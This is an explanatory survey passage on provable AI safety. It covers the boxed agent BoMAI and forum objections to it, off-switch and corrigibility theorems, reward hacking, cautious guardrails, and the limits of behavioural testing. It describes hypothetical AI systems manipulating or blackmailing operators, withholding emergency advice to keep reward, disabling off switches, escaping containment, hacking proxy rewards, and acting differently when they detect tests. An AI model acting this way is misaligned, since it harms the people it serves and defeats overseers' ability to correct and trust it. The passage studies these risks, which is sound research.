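Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of small control tasks for reinforcement learners. For each of ten tasks, they picked the agent with the smallest neural network among those that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and the environment's size by how many numbers describe its state.

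Networks tended to be wider for larger environments. Balancing a pendulum, which has three state variables, took a width of 8, and a walking task with 24 state variables took a width of 400. But a harder version of the walking task, also with 24 state variables, took a width of 1,600, so the size of the environment was not the only influence.

This is very weak evidence for the assumption. People chose the widths of these networks, often without trying to minimize them. Many of the networks also choose actions directly, without predicting the environment. Most importantly, the tasks differ from one another in many ways, whereas the assumption compares a model of a room with a model of the same room plus part of the world outside it. Cohen and colleagues say the next step would be to compare environments where one contains the other, but they found no data for this. They present their figures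 as a sign that researchers can test the assumption, not as a settled answer.

There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, because the operator thinks about the outside world while in the room, and an accurate model of the room has to include some of those thoughts. David Krueger, an AI researcher, suggested in the forum discussion that a model could reuse this work to predict outside events with little extra work. Cohen replied, plausibly but without proof, that the operator would not imagine everything outside that matters for accurate predictions, so some extra work would remain.

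### Objections from the forum

Cohen offered prizes for good comments on the draft. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, won most of the money. The draft penalised computation time instead of memory, but most of their objections apply to either penalty.

Christiano argued that the theorem is much weaker than the intuition behind it. The intuition is that BoMAI never has a reason to interfere with the outside world, but the theorem shows only that it eventually stops having one. He pointed out that such a result does not need a special penalty. If BoMAI acts on the memory-cell model, the two models will predict different outcomes, and if the memory-cell model is wrong, it loses probability. This can happen only finitely many times, so BoMAI eventually stops acting on that model, but it may have tried many times to tamper with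 its memory by then.

Cohen accepted that this reasoning works but said he wanted a proof that didn't rely on trial and error with unsafe plans. His penalty makes the memory-cell model improbable before BoMAI has acted on it. Christiano answered that other bad models could cause similar trouble, and that the theorem excludes them only in the limit. Christiano is right about the theorem. The penalty may still help from the first episode, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

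Dai objected to the draft's description of BoMAI as "benign". He argued that an agent that maximises the operator's reward may do best by manipulating the operator, and put the probability of this above 90% if episodes and answers are long enough. He was less worried about hypnosis than about BoMAI persuading the operator of a world view that implies being generous to it. The operator might then spread these ideas after leaving, which could do lasting damage even though BoMAI did not intend it.

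Cohen replied that a catastrophe outside would be a surprising accident, since BoMAI would have no incentive to cause one. He also suggested adding a second person to watch the operator for signs of manipulation and end the episode if any appeared. He said that if one arrangement failed, people could try another. Dai answered that repeated attempts would give BoMAI more chances to find a catastrophic form of manipulation. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues make manipulation more plausible than it was in 2019, but they do not show that it would spread.

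In another of Dai's examples, which involves no elaborate manipulation, the operator describes some symptoms and asks BoMAI whether they need emergency treatment. If they do, saying so would send the operator out of the room and BoMAI would earn nothing for the remaining steps, so it would answer no. Dai later suggested giving one reward for the whole episode, which would remove the incentive to keep the operator in the room.

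The published paper also considers blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the threat would not be credible, because BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could choose to do nothing after leaving. This argument works if the operator recognises the threat and knows which actions would carry it out.

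Dai's most highly rewarded objection, which won $120, concerned the world-models. The simplest program that predicts the operator well might simulate a simple universe rather than describe physics. Intelligent beings might evolve in that universe and work out that somebody is using their output as predictions. These beings could predict accurately until BoMAI relied on them, then make a false prediction that steers it towards something they want.

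Cohen argued that a program that predicts well and later betrays its user must be slower or more complicated than one that only predicts well. Dai replied that describing beings who would invent prediction methods might take less code than writing out all those methods. Cohen estimated about a one-in-five chance that such programs could dominate at some finite time under the draft's prior, and conceded that this was very high. Christiano noted that the theorem allows such beings to cause trouble any finite number of times.

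The Space Requirements Assumption in the published version does not remove this worry, because it covers only models that are already ε-accurate about the entire future. Before any model reaches that standard, BoMAI will rely on approximations, which may use less memory than the true model, and the assumption does not establish whether they are benign.

### The published version and the 2021 follow-up

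The draft relied on four assumptions and an antechamber that would give the departing operator amnesia. In response to Dai, Cohen replaced "benign" with "unambitious" in the title, although the papers still use "benign" for world-models. The title includes "asymptotically" because he had proved only that BoMAI eventually becomes unambitious.

Cohen changed the prior because of another of Christiano's objections. The draft penalised the time a world-model took to run, but not the time needed to work out the model's description. A slow model could therefore avoid the penalty by computing its answers for a huge number of episodes in advance and storing them in a table. Christiano estimated that the penalty would have no effect until long after BoMAI had become extremely capable. Cohen first revised how the prior measured complexity. For the AAAI version, he replaced the time penalty with the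 memory penalty, which made the antechamber and two of the assumptions unnecessary.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, specified the rest of the prior. A program with S internal states and ℓ memory cells now counts as using ℓ + log₂ S cells. This matters because a program can also store information in its states, and doubling their number is equivalent to adding one cell. If N(S) is the number of possible programs with S states, the prior is proportional to

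β^(ℓ + log₂ S) / (S² × N(S)).

They proved that this prior has finite entropy, which the results on exploration and ability require. The safety theorem and its proof stayed the same.

The follow-up also describes two variants that aim for correct answers instead of merely convincing ones. One puts a debate in the box, with two AIs arguing for opposite answers to a question and a human judge picking the winner. Either AI could gain by seizing control of the judging in an ordinary debate, but in the boxed version both lose if the door opens before the debate ends.

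In the other variant, BoMAI tries to improve the operator's predictions. At the end of each episode, the operator estimates the probability of some event, and BoMAI's objective is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. An estimate of 80% for an event that occurs scores −0.22, and an estimate of 50% scores −0.69. BoMAI predicts the outcomes with a model in which its own actions cannot affect them, so it has no incentive to rig them. But it may not answer the question it was asked. Discussing a similar idea on the forum, Cohen imagined someone asking for a cure for cancer and being told that the gaps in their knowledge of economics were more important.

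### Time, computation and the room

Unlike the payment wrapper's theorem, BoMAI's theorem assumes a particular objective, prior and planning method, and its guarantee holds only after an unknown number of episodes.

Cohen considered letting the mentor control the early episodes until the dangerous period had passed. He found that this could cover the time needed to reject the memory-cell model, but not the time BoMAI needs to learn the consequences of its own actions, because that learning finishes later the more episodes the mentor controls.

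The published paper gives an informal reason to expect safety earlier. BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, probably long before it knew enough about the outside world to form dangerous plans. Cohen and colleagues call this argument hand-waving. It is plausible for the ordinary ways BoMAI might go wrong, but does not answer Dai's objection about simulated beings, who would have their own reasons to mislead BoMAI.

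Nobody can run BoMAI as defined, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. Its planning method also compares every possible sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Cohen suggested using a more practical search instead, but he acknowledged that each approximation would need a new check that it didn't undermine safety. Training an existing AI system on short episodes in a sealed room is therefore not enough to make the theorem apply to it.

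The safety argument also depends on the room. Cohen and colleagues propose putting the operator in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete boxes. A metal cage around the outside blocks radio signals, and the operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises while the door is locked, an automatic mechanism erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure, killing the operator, though they consider this occupational risk much smaller than a coal miner's.

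Cohen and colleagues' argument that the room is sealed assumes that information travels only through matter, vibrations, light or gravitational waves. They also consider whether the operator could send a signal by blocking neutrinos, but dismiss this because a person stops only about one every few years. The glass box's supports are a bigger problem because they carry vibrations. They propose damping these vibrations and masking the rest with noise, but they don't solve the engineering and aim only to keep the leaked information below a chosen number of bits.

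One forum commenter objected that such an argument can prove escape impossible only under a particular model of physics, and that a superintelligent AI may understand physics better than its designers. Cohen replied that a person with only their body's energy is very unlikely to have an undiscovered way of sending signals.

The same commenter thought BoMAI would be safe mainly because the operator is easy to manipulate. An AI that can get full reward by talking has no reason to attempt anything harder, so training operators to resist manipulation would make breaking out of the room relatively more attractive. Cohen disagreed because he thought the safety came from the room's seal, but he accepted that the commenter would be right if the room leaked.

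## What can be proved about an agent from its objective?

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. BoMAI's design addresses this partly with a locked door. Other researchers have looked for objectives that would make an agent accept correction whether or not it is confined. They call such an agent corrigible. Their theorems concern ideal agents, which have a precisely defined objective and choose the best action for it. The theorems don't cover whether training gives a real system the intended objective.

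### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models shutdown as a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering one action, whose value to the human is U. It can act immediately without asking the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or defer by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to get as much value as possible for the human, but only the human knows U.

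Suppose the robot believes that U is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60. Acting is worth 10 on average. If the robot defers, a human who never makes mistakes will allow the action only when U is positive. This happens 60% of the time, and U averages 30 in those cases, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The robot gains 8 by deferring because the human stops it whenever acting would do harm.

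Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, whatever the robot believes about U, deferring to a human who always chooses correctly is never worse than the best alternative. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot leaves the switch alone because the human's decision carries information about U, not because it has any built-in respect for the switch.

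Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whatever U is. A human who was always wrong would allow only the harmful actions, which would be worth −8 on average. Deferring is therefore worth

18(1 − ε) − 8ε = 18 − 26ε,

which is more than 10 only while ε is below about 0.31.

This threshold falls as the robot learns. If it narrows its belief to the range from −4 to 24, acting is still worth 10, but deferring is worth about 10.29 − 10.57ε. The robot then defers only if the human errs less than about 2.7% of the time. If the robot is certain that U equals 10, it gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human and loses expected value by deferring to one who sometimes errs.

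A second theorem covers beliefs that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's gain from deferring is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty therefore favours deferring only if the human's choices depend on U in the right way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

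Designers might try to strengthen the incentive by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In the simulations, this made the robot defer more but reduced its value to the human, especially when the robot had many actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the robot loses nothing by consulting the human and that the human's decision is its only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and decide for itself. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds that an agent might not value learning, or might doubt that the human's response will reveal the human's actual preferences.

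Even a perfectly rational human may be too poorly informed for the robot to defer to. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with an assistant that gets code for deleting some files from another agent and vets it. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

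| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, for an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the human makes no mistakes. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

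### When the agent's model is wrong

The off-switch theorems assume that the robot reasons correctly about what the human might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed what can happen if a programmer has made a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the robot considers both equally likely. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. But there is a 10% chance that somebody wrote a plus sign instead of the minus sign. If so, the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than those of the safe action and shutdown, so nothing the human does can change the robot's choice.

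The robot is uncertain about θ and may learn it perfectly from the human's orders. It ignores the shutdown order because it has no doubt about the formula, and the mistake is in the formula. With probability 5%, the formula is wrong and θ is 1, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. The other 95% of cases are worth at most 2 each and so add at most 1.9, which means the human expects to lose by using the robot.

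A sign error is a realistic mistake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports that a bug reversed the sign of the reward while OpenAI was training a language model. The model learned to write fluent text of the kind that human raters had scored lowest.

Carey then tested some repairs. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which has a value of 0.9. But a faulty robot that can avoid reaching the switch will do so. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes a correctly programmed robot shut down too, so it does no work. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have received works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding the switch slightly increases it, for example because the robot can reuse the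 switch's parts.

One reply is that a robot should sometimes disobey. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others as finding that a robot with a good model of an imperfect human can serve that human better than one that follows every order. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this behaviour is desirable or a flaw. The reply is right about robots with good models, but people mainly need an off switch in case the robot's model is wrong.

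Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for bad models. The robot obeys for a trial period and then checks whether its model would have predicted the human's orders. If the predictions were poor, it defers from then on. Carey gave a counterexample in which the robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. Its predictions look perfect, so it passes the test and then performs the bad action every time.

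Carey and Everitt later proved in *Human Control* (2023) that a CIRL agent shuts down appropriately if it knows the human's values and observations, it can control its own shutdown, and the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily. These conditions may not all be necessary, and a designer would have trouble checking the first two.

Carey suggested a small shutdown module that engineers could verify and that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. This is close to containment, but he also requires that the agent have no incentive to remove the module, which depends on the agent's objective.

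### Ranking obedience above the task

Another way to get obedience is to reward it directly. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five objectives, in descending order of importance:

1. Ask for permission. The agent scores +1 for proposing an action and waiting, and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth. The agent scores +1 if all its statements are true and −1 otherwise.
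4. Avoid irreversible effects. The agent loses up to 1 point for changing how well it could achieve various other goals.
5. Do the task, whose value lies between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights α₁ to α₅. Suppose B is 1, every irreversible effect costs the full point, and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. If the agent switches from acting alone to asking, it gains 2 × 7 = 14 on the first objective. At worst it loses 8 on truthfulness, 3 on irreversible effects and 2 on the task, or 13 in total. Asking is therefore better whatever the task offers. Nayebi proves that this works whenever

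α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B × α₅,

and he derives truthfulness and caution from similar conditions on the other weights.

The theorem covers a single round, and its conclusion is close to its premise, since an agent that values asking above everything else will ask. The theorem does not assume that the human is rational, which is an advantage over the off-switch game. But the agent does nothing without approval, so its usefulness depends on how much the human can review. The agent may also choose whichever permitted true statements lead to the highest task score, and these can persuade the human.

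Nayebi also proves that corrigibility does not guarantee benefit. If every action is worth −2 and the human always approves, a perfectly corrigible agent does harm every time. To guarantee a benefit, he assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever acting would be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is not harmful on average.

The objectives in a real system would be learned approximations. For a single round, Nayebi bounds the probability of a violation by a constant times the total error. With the weights above, the constant is about 2.3, so a total error of 0.01 gives a probability of at most 2.3%. The abstract describes the error as a mean squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any possible situation. Training normally measures average error on examples, which may be tiny even if the learned objectives are badly wrong in a few situations. An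 agent that searches for high scores is likely to find those situations.

The extension to many rounds is much weaker. Asking for permission now might reduce the agent's rewards later, so the immediate gain from asking has to exceed anything at stake in later rounds. Nayebi shows that, even in the best case, the weights can achieve this only if the agent's discount factor is below 1/3, so each round counts for less than a third as much as the one before. A reward five rounds away then counts for less than half a percent of a reward now, so the agent could hardly plan. For higher discount factors, he suggests limiting the size of rewards. But applying the same limit to every round also shrinks the immediate gain, so this cannot satisfy the condition if the discount factor is 1/2 or more.

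The bound on violations also grows quickly with time. With a discount factor of 0.3, the bound for ten rounds is more than 72,000 times the bound for one. The guarantee of a net benefit over many rounds applies only if the average task value in every safe situation is at least B, which is also the maximum possible. Even then, the formula allows no error. This proof gives almost no assurance about an agent with long-term plans, though a better proof might avoid these limits.

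The agent's successors are safe in this model because they inherit its five objectives exactly. If an attacker could have rewritten those objectives, someone has to check the altered agent, and Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide for every such agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Like the HaltHarm argument by Alfonseca and colleagues, the proof rules out a general algorithm but not the verification of a particular agent.

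Nayebi proposes checking only a fixed number of steps by running the agent repeatedly and estimating how often it misbehaves. He defines a safe agent as one with zero probability of misbehaving within those steps. But the test in his proof accepts any agent whose estimated rate is below one quarter, so it would normally pass an agent that misbehaves in a tenth of its runs.

### Why behaviour does not reveal preferences

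Nayebi's fifth objective still requires somebody to specify the task's value. People can't write down everything they care about, so an agent might instead learn it from what they do. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most demanding version of this idea, in which an AI infers an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone cannot determine such a function. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions. Suppose Alice chooses tea whenever she is offered tea or coffee. At least three descriptions fit:

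| What Alice wants | How she chooses | What a helpful AI should bring |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | Always picks what she wants most | Tea |
| Coffee | Always picks what she wants least | Coffee |
| Neither in particular | Picks tea out of habit | Either |

More observations of Alice do not help, because each description can be extended to fit what she would do in every possible situation. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists limits on deducing preferences among the proven cases of non-identifiability, in which no amount of data can recover the hidden structure.

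Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude the second description of Alice, absurd as it seems. By adding a few lines to the shortest program that reproduces all of Alice's behaviour, we can turn it into a perfectly rational planner and a reward for doing whatever Alice does. A few different lines give a perfectly irrational planner and the opposite reward, or a planner that ignores rewards altogether. Any correct description of Alice must reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the original program. All three descriptions are therefore almost as simple as possible.

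They also argue, less formally, that the description we would consider correct is probably more complicated, because it has to separate Alice's wishes from her biases and mistakes. An AI that uses the wrong description may do very badly by her standards.

Learning preferences may still be possible despite this result. People understand each other's wishes fairly well, apparently because they share assumptions about how people think. An AI's designers can supply such assumptions. For example, the off-switch game includes the assumption that the human usually chooses the better option. But designers cannot derive these assumptions from observed behaviour, so any theorem that an agent will learn what people want needs a premise about human psychology or about what counts as a mistake.

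### Rewards that cannot be exploited

If the learned reward will be imperfect, we might at least want a proxy that is safe to increase. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if an agent can change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) so that the proxy reward rises and the true reward falls. An unhackable proxy may miss some improvements in the true reward, but a policy change that raises the proxy never lowers the true reward.

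The owner of a cleaning robot might value a clean kitchen at 2 points and a clean bedroom at 1, while the robot's proxy objective gives 1 point for the kitchen and none for the bedroom.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the bedroom | 1 | 0 |
| Clean the kitchen | 2 | 1 |
| Clean both | 3 | 1 |

If these are the robot's only policies, the proxy is unhackable, because no policy has a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than another. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. If it cleans the kitchen with probability 10% and otherwise does nothing, it gets a proxy reward of 0.1 and a true reward of 0.2 on average. Its proxy reward is then higher than if it always cleaned the bedroom, but its true reward is lower, since always cleaning the bedroom has a true reward of 1.

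Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can use any randomised policy, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. An agent's expected reward is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward for that action. If two reward functions rank policies differently, and neither treats all policies as equally good, some small change in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. When policies can vary continuously, the agent can make that change, and so can increase its proxy reward while reducing the true one.

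The theorem shows that no simplified reward is safe to increase in every way, but it does not measure how much damage can result. For example, a robot that fully maximises the kitchen score always cleans the kitchen, so it still gets at least 2 of the possible 3. A useful guarantee for an imperfect reward has to limit either the size of the reward's errors, as Nayebi assumes, or the policies the agent may use.

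### Can a value learner be safe with probability 1?

Suppose that somebody solves all these problems and builds an agent that knows exactly what counts as evidence about human values. In a post titled *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Michael Cohen, one of BoMAI's designers, argued that we still could not prove it safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. His argument can be set out as follows:

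1. A value learner has to be able to learn almost any utility function, depending on what it observes.
2. Some finite sequence of observations would therefore convince it that people are better off dead.
3. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory. There is a tiny but positive probability that they will flip exactly the bits needed to make the agent's memory contain that sequence.
4. The agent is therefore unsafe at some point with positive probability, so it is not safe with probability 1.

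Cohen thought such an agent could still have an asymptotic guarantee. In the long run, the proportion of flipped bits almost certainly settles at some small rate, which a competent learner should be able to handle. He admitted this is hard to justify without a concrete design.

The conclusion is weaker than the post's title suggests. An agent with a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster is not safe with probability 1, and Cohen wrote that he would accept the risk from cosmic rays. One commenter objected to the title for this reason and suggested guaranteeing instead that, with probability close to 1, the agent is within a chosen margin of the best possible behaviour by some known time. Cosmic rays do not rule out this guarantee, because the small probability of failure can include their effect.

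The argument also has little to do with value learning. Suppose the payment wrapper has paid out 96, stored in binary as 64 + 32. If a cosmic ray clears the bit for 64, the stored total becomes 32, and the wrapper will pay out another 68, for a real total of 164. This takes one bit flip, whereas Cohen's scenario needs enough flips to write a whole false history. A value learner may have its own weak points, though, because computers usually store a number's sign in one bit, and Carey's example shows what a wrong sign can do.

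The theorem about the wrapper holds only because it excludes hardware faults from its model and includes the processor in the trusted base. A theorem about a value learner could make the same assumptions. Engineers can also make faults rarer. If the wrapper keeps three copies of its total and uses the majority value, and each copy is wrong with an independent probability of one in a billion, the chance that two or more are wrong is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is still above zero. A concrete wall has no memory to corrupt, but it could collapse in an earthquake. Cohen's argument therefore applies to contained systems too, once we include every physical fault that could defeat the container.

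### Guarantees that start earlier

Several designs aim for a high probability of safety from the first action. A commenter on Cohen's post pointed to one of them, Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent either acts or lets a human advisor act. It acts only if it is confident enough that the advisor might have taken the same action.

The proof assumes that the advisor never causes an irreversible disaster and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. It also assumes that the environment has finitely many states. Under these assumptions, the agent's total loss compared with ideal behaviour has a known limit. The agent can take an action without first seeing the advisor take it in exactly the same situation, because it can generalise from what it has observed.

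*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent that assigns a probability to each of many world-models. It takes the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to at least β, a number just below 1. It judges each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of those models predicts for it. If no plan looks good enough, the agent hands the decision to a human mentor.

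They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability at least 1 − δ, never cause an event of a given kind that has not happened before. The designers choose δ, and they do not have to list the events in advance. The main steps are as follows:

1. Let E be the event. Take the true world-model and a "doom" model, which is identical except that all rewards are zero once E has happened.
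2. Until E happens, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can change their relative probabilities.
3. The probability that the agent assigns to the true model may fall by bad luck, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. By step 2, the same limit applies to the doom model until E happens.
4. The models that the agent leaves out have a total probability of at most 1 − β. If this is less than δ times the doom model's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent never leaves the doom model out.
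5. In the doom model, causing E earns nothing from then on. The agent therefore avoids E or asks the mentor.

For example, if the doom model starts with a probability of one in a thousand and δ is 1%, β has to be above 0.99999. An event that takes longer to describe will have a less probable doom model, so protecting against it requires more pessimism. The theorem does not rule out the mentor causing E, and after that the agent may cause it too.

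Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help approaches zero. These two results are asymptotic, but the safety result holds from the start. All these results assume that the true world-model is among those the agent considers. The agent is an idealization, because no computer could compare all these models exactly. Cohen said in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, that he had been trying to build a practical version and had found it tricky.

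*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) later applied the same caution to an agent that imitates a human demonstrator. The agent deliberately underestimates the probability that the demonstrator would take each action, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If an event would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, a theorem in the paper limits how likely it is with the agent in charge.

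Developers of language models already use a simpler form of imitation as a safeguard: they train a model to earn rewards but penalise it for departing too far from a base model that only predicts text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty can fail when the base model is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted person. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor gives some probability to actions that the person would never take. If it gives such an action a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty for always choosing it there is only the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9, which a large enough reward can outweigh. If the base model were the actual person, the probability would be zero and the penalty infinite. The paper proposes the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do" instead, which returns to the cautious imitator.

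*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a cautious guardrail that checks an agent's actions from outside. The guardrail uses many hypotheses about the world, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Because the true hypothesis is unknown, the guardrail takes the highest probability of harm among the hypotheses that are still plausible, and blocks the action if it is too high.

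The proof uses the same fact as step 3 above. Suppose the true hypothesis starts with a probability of 10%, and we accept a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. With probability at least 95%, the true hypothesis never falls below 0.5%. If the guardrail considers every hypothesis above that level, it includes the true one, so its figure is at least as high as the real probability of harm. Suppose three hypotheses remain:

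| Hypothesis | Current probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

Averaging over the three gives a risk of about 0.8%, which might seem acceptable. The guardrail reports 60%, because C could still be true. It will block many harmless actions, and more of them when the true hypothesis has a lower starting probability. If that probability were one in a billion, the guardrail would have to include every hypothesis with a probability above 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and one of them would probably predict harm from almost any action.

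Unlike the off-switch game's guarantee, this one requires no assumptions about the agent's objective, but the guardrail needs a correct definition of harm, a set of hypotheses that includes the truth, and enough computing power to find the worst plausible hypothesis. The guardrail also limits the risk of each action separately, so a thousand actions with a 1% risk each could still make harm almost certain. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes building such a guardrail from a "Scientist AI", a system trained to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

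## What can be proved about a trained network?

The off-switch game and the proofs about cautious learners stipulate their agents' objectives. Developers would have to train a neural network to build one of these agents, or a Scientist AI, and training doesn't let them write an objective directly into the network. The theorems apply to the trained network only if training happens to produce the agent they describe.

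### Why low loss is not enough

A neural network is a formula that contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Let f(x; w) be its output for input x when its parameters are w. Training starts from random parameters and repeatedly changes them a little to reduce a loss, such as

L(w) = the average of (f(x; w) − y)² over the training examples,

where y is the right answer for x.

The loss depends only on the network's outputs for those examples. Suppose every example has x between 0 and 1, and the right answer is always x. Many networks are built from units that compute relu(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. One network might compute relu(x) and another relu(x) + relu(−x). Both have a loss of zero, so the loss gives no basis for choosing between them. But at x = −1, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

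Objectives raise the same difficulty, because systems with different objectives can earn the same reward in training. Suppose developers reward a robot for asking permission before it acts. A robot that shares its operator's objective will earn the full reward, but so will a robot whose only objective is the reward. If a supervisor was always present in training, a robot that asks only when it detects a supervisor will earn the full reward too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem about deferring to a human covers only the first robot. The question of whether a trained system has the objective its developers intended is called the inner alignment problem.

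A theorem of the form "an agent that maximises U is safe" therefore proves a particular network safe only when combined with a proof that the network maximises U, at least approximately. Nayebi's result for learned objectives requires a limit on the largest possible error, and a low loss does not provide one. If the right answer at x = −1 is 0, the second network above has an error of 1 there despite its perfect score in training.

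### What tests of behaviour can establish

Developers could look for such differences by testing the system. In a preprint, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that tests of behaviour alone cannot verify alignment. His theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tester observes only a finite set of interactions.
- The system's behaviour may depend on signals that hint at whether it is being tested.
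- Two possible policies behave identically in every tested interaction and differently in some others.

It concludes that no test of this kind can distinguish the two policies. The proof shows that each record the tester might see has the same probability under both policies, so no way of judging the records can tell the policies apart.

The theorem is correct, but its third assumption is almost the same as its conclusion. The proof also doesn't need the hints about testing. The networks relu(x) and relu(x) + relu(−x) differ only when x is negative, so no test with x between 0 and 1 can distinguish them, even though neither network can recognise a test.

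Hints about testing matter for a different reason. If tests are a random sample of the situations that a system will meet in use, they can at least show that failures are rare. That inference breaks down if the system can tell tests from real use. Santos-Grueiro derives a bound on how far it can break down:

V ≤ √(2I).

Here I is the information, in natural-logarithm units, that the system's observations carry about whether it is being tested. V is the largest difference in the probability of any kind of action between testing and real use. If I is zero, V is zero, and the tests are representative. If I is 0.0002, the probability of a harmful action could still be up to two percentage points higher in real use than in testing.

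The paper's claim holds if "verify" means establishing for certain what a system would do in every situation. The claim does not rule out good evidence that harmful actions will be rare, as long as the system cannot recognise tests. A capable system is hard to keep from recognising them, because tests differ from real use in many small ways.

A simulation in the paper shows how large the difference can be. An agent has to cross a grid that contains deadly lava. In the tests, guardrails always mark the safe bridge, but in deployment they appear only half the time. A robust agent always avoids the lava. A conditional agent does so only when it sees guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 episodes in each setting, they failed at these rates:

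| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Conditional | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Santos-Grueiro specified both agents himself, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but gives no evidence about how often training produces the second kind of agent. Testers would also have quickly noticed the difference between the agents if they had removed the guardrails from some of their layouts.

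His other experiment used a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B. He trained it on about 1,500 examples to output a refusal label if its instructions described an evaluation and a compliance label if they described deployment. With the same instructions as in training, the model chose the intended label for every new prompt. In 2,880 trials with reworded instructions, it did so only 459 times, and 1,920 of its outputs contained no valid label. The model had apparently learned to react to particular phrases, not to recognise evaluations in general. The experiment shows that ordinary training methods can produce a model that switches behaviour when tested, but it doesn't show that such models arise by accident, because the training rewarded the switch.

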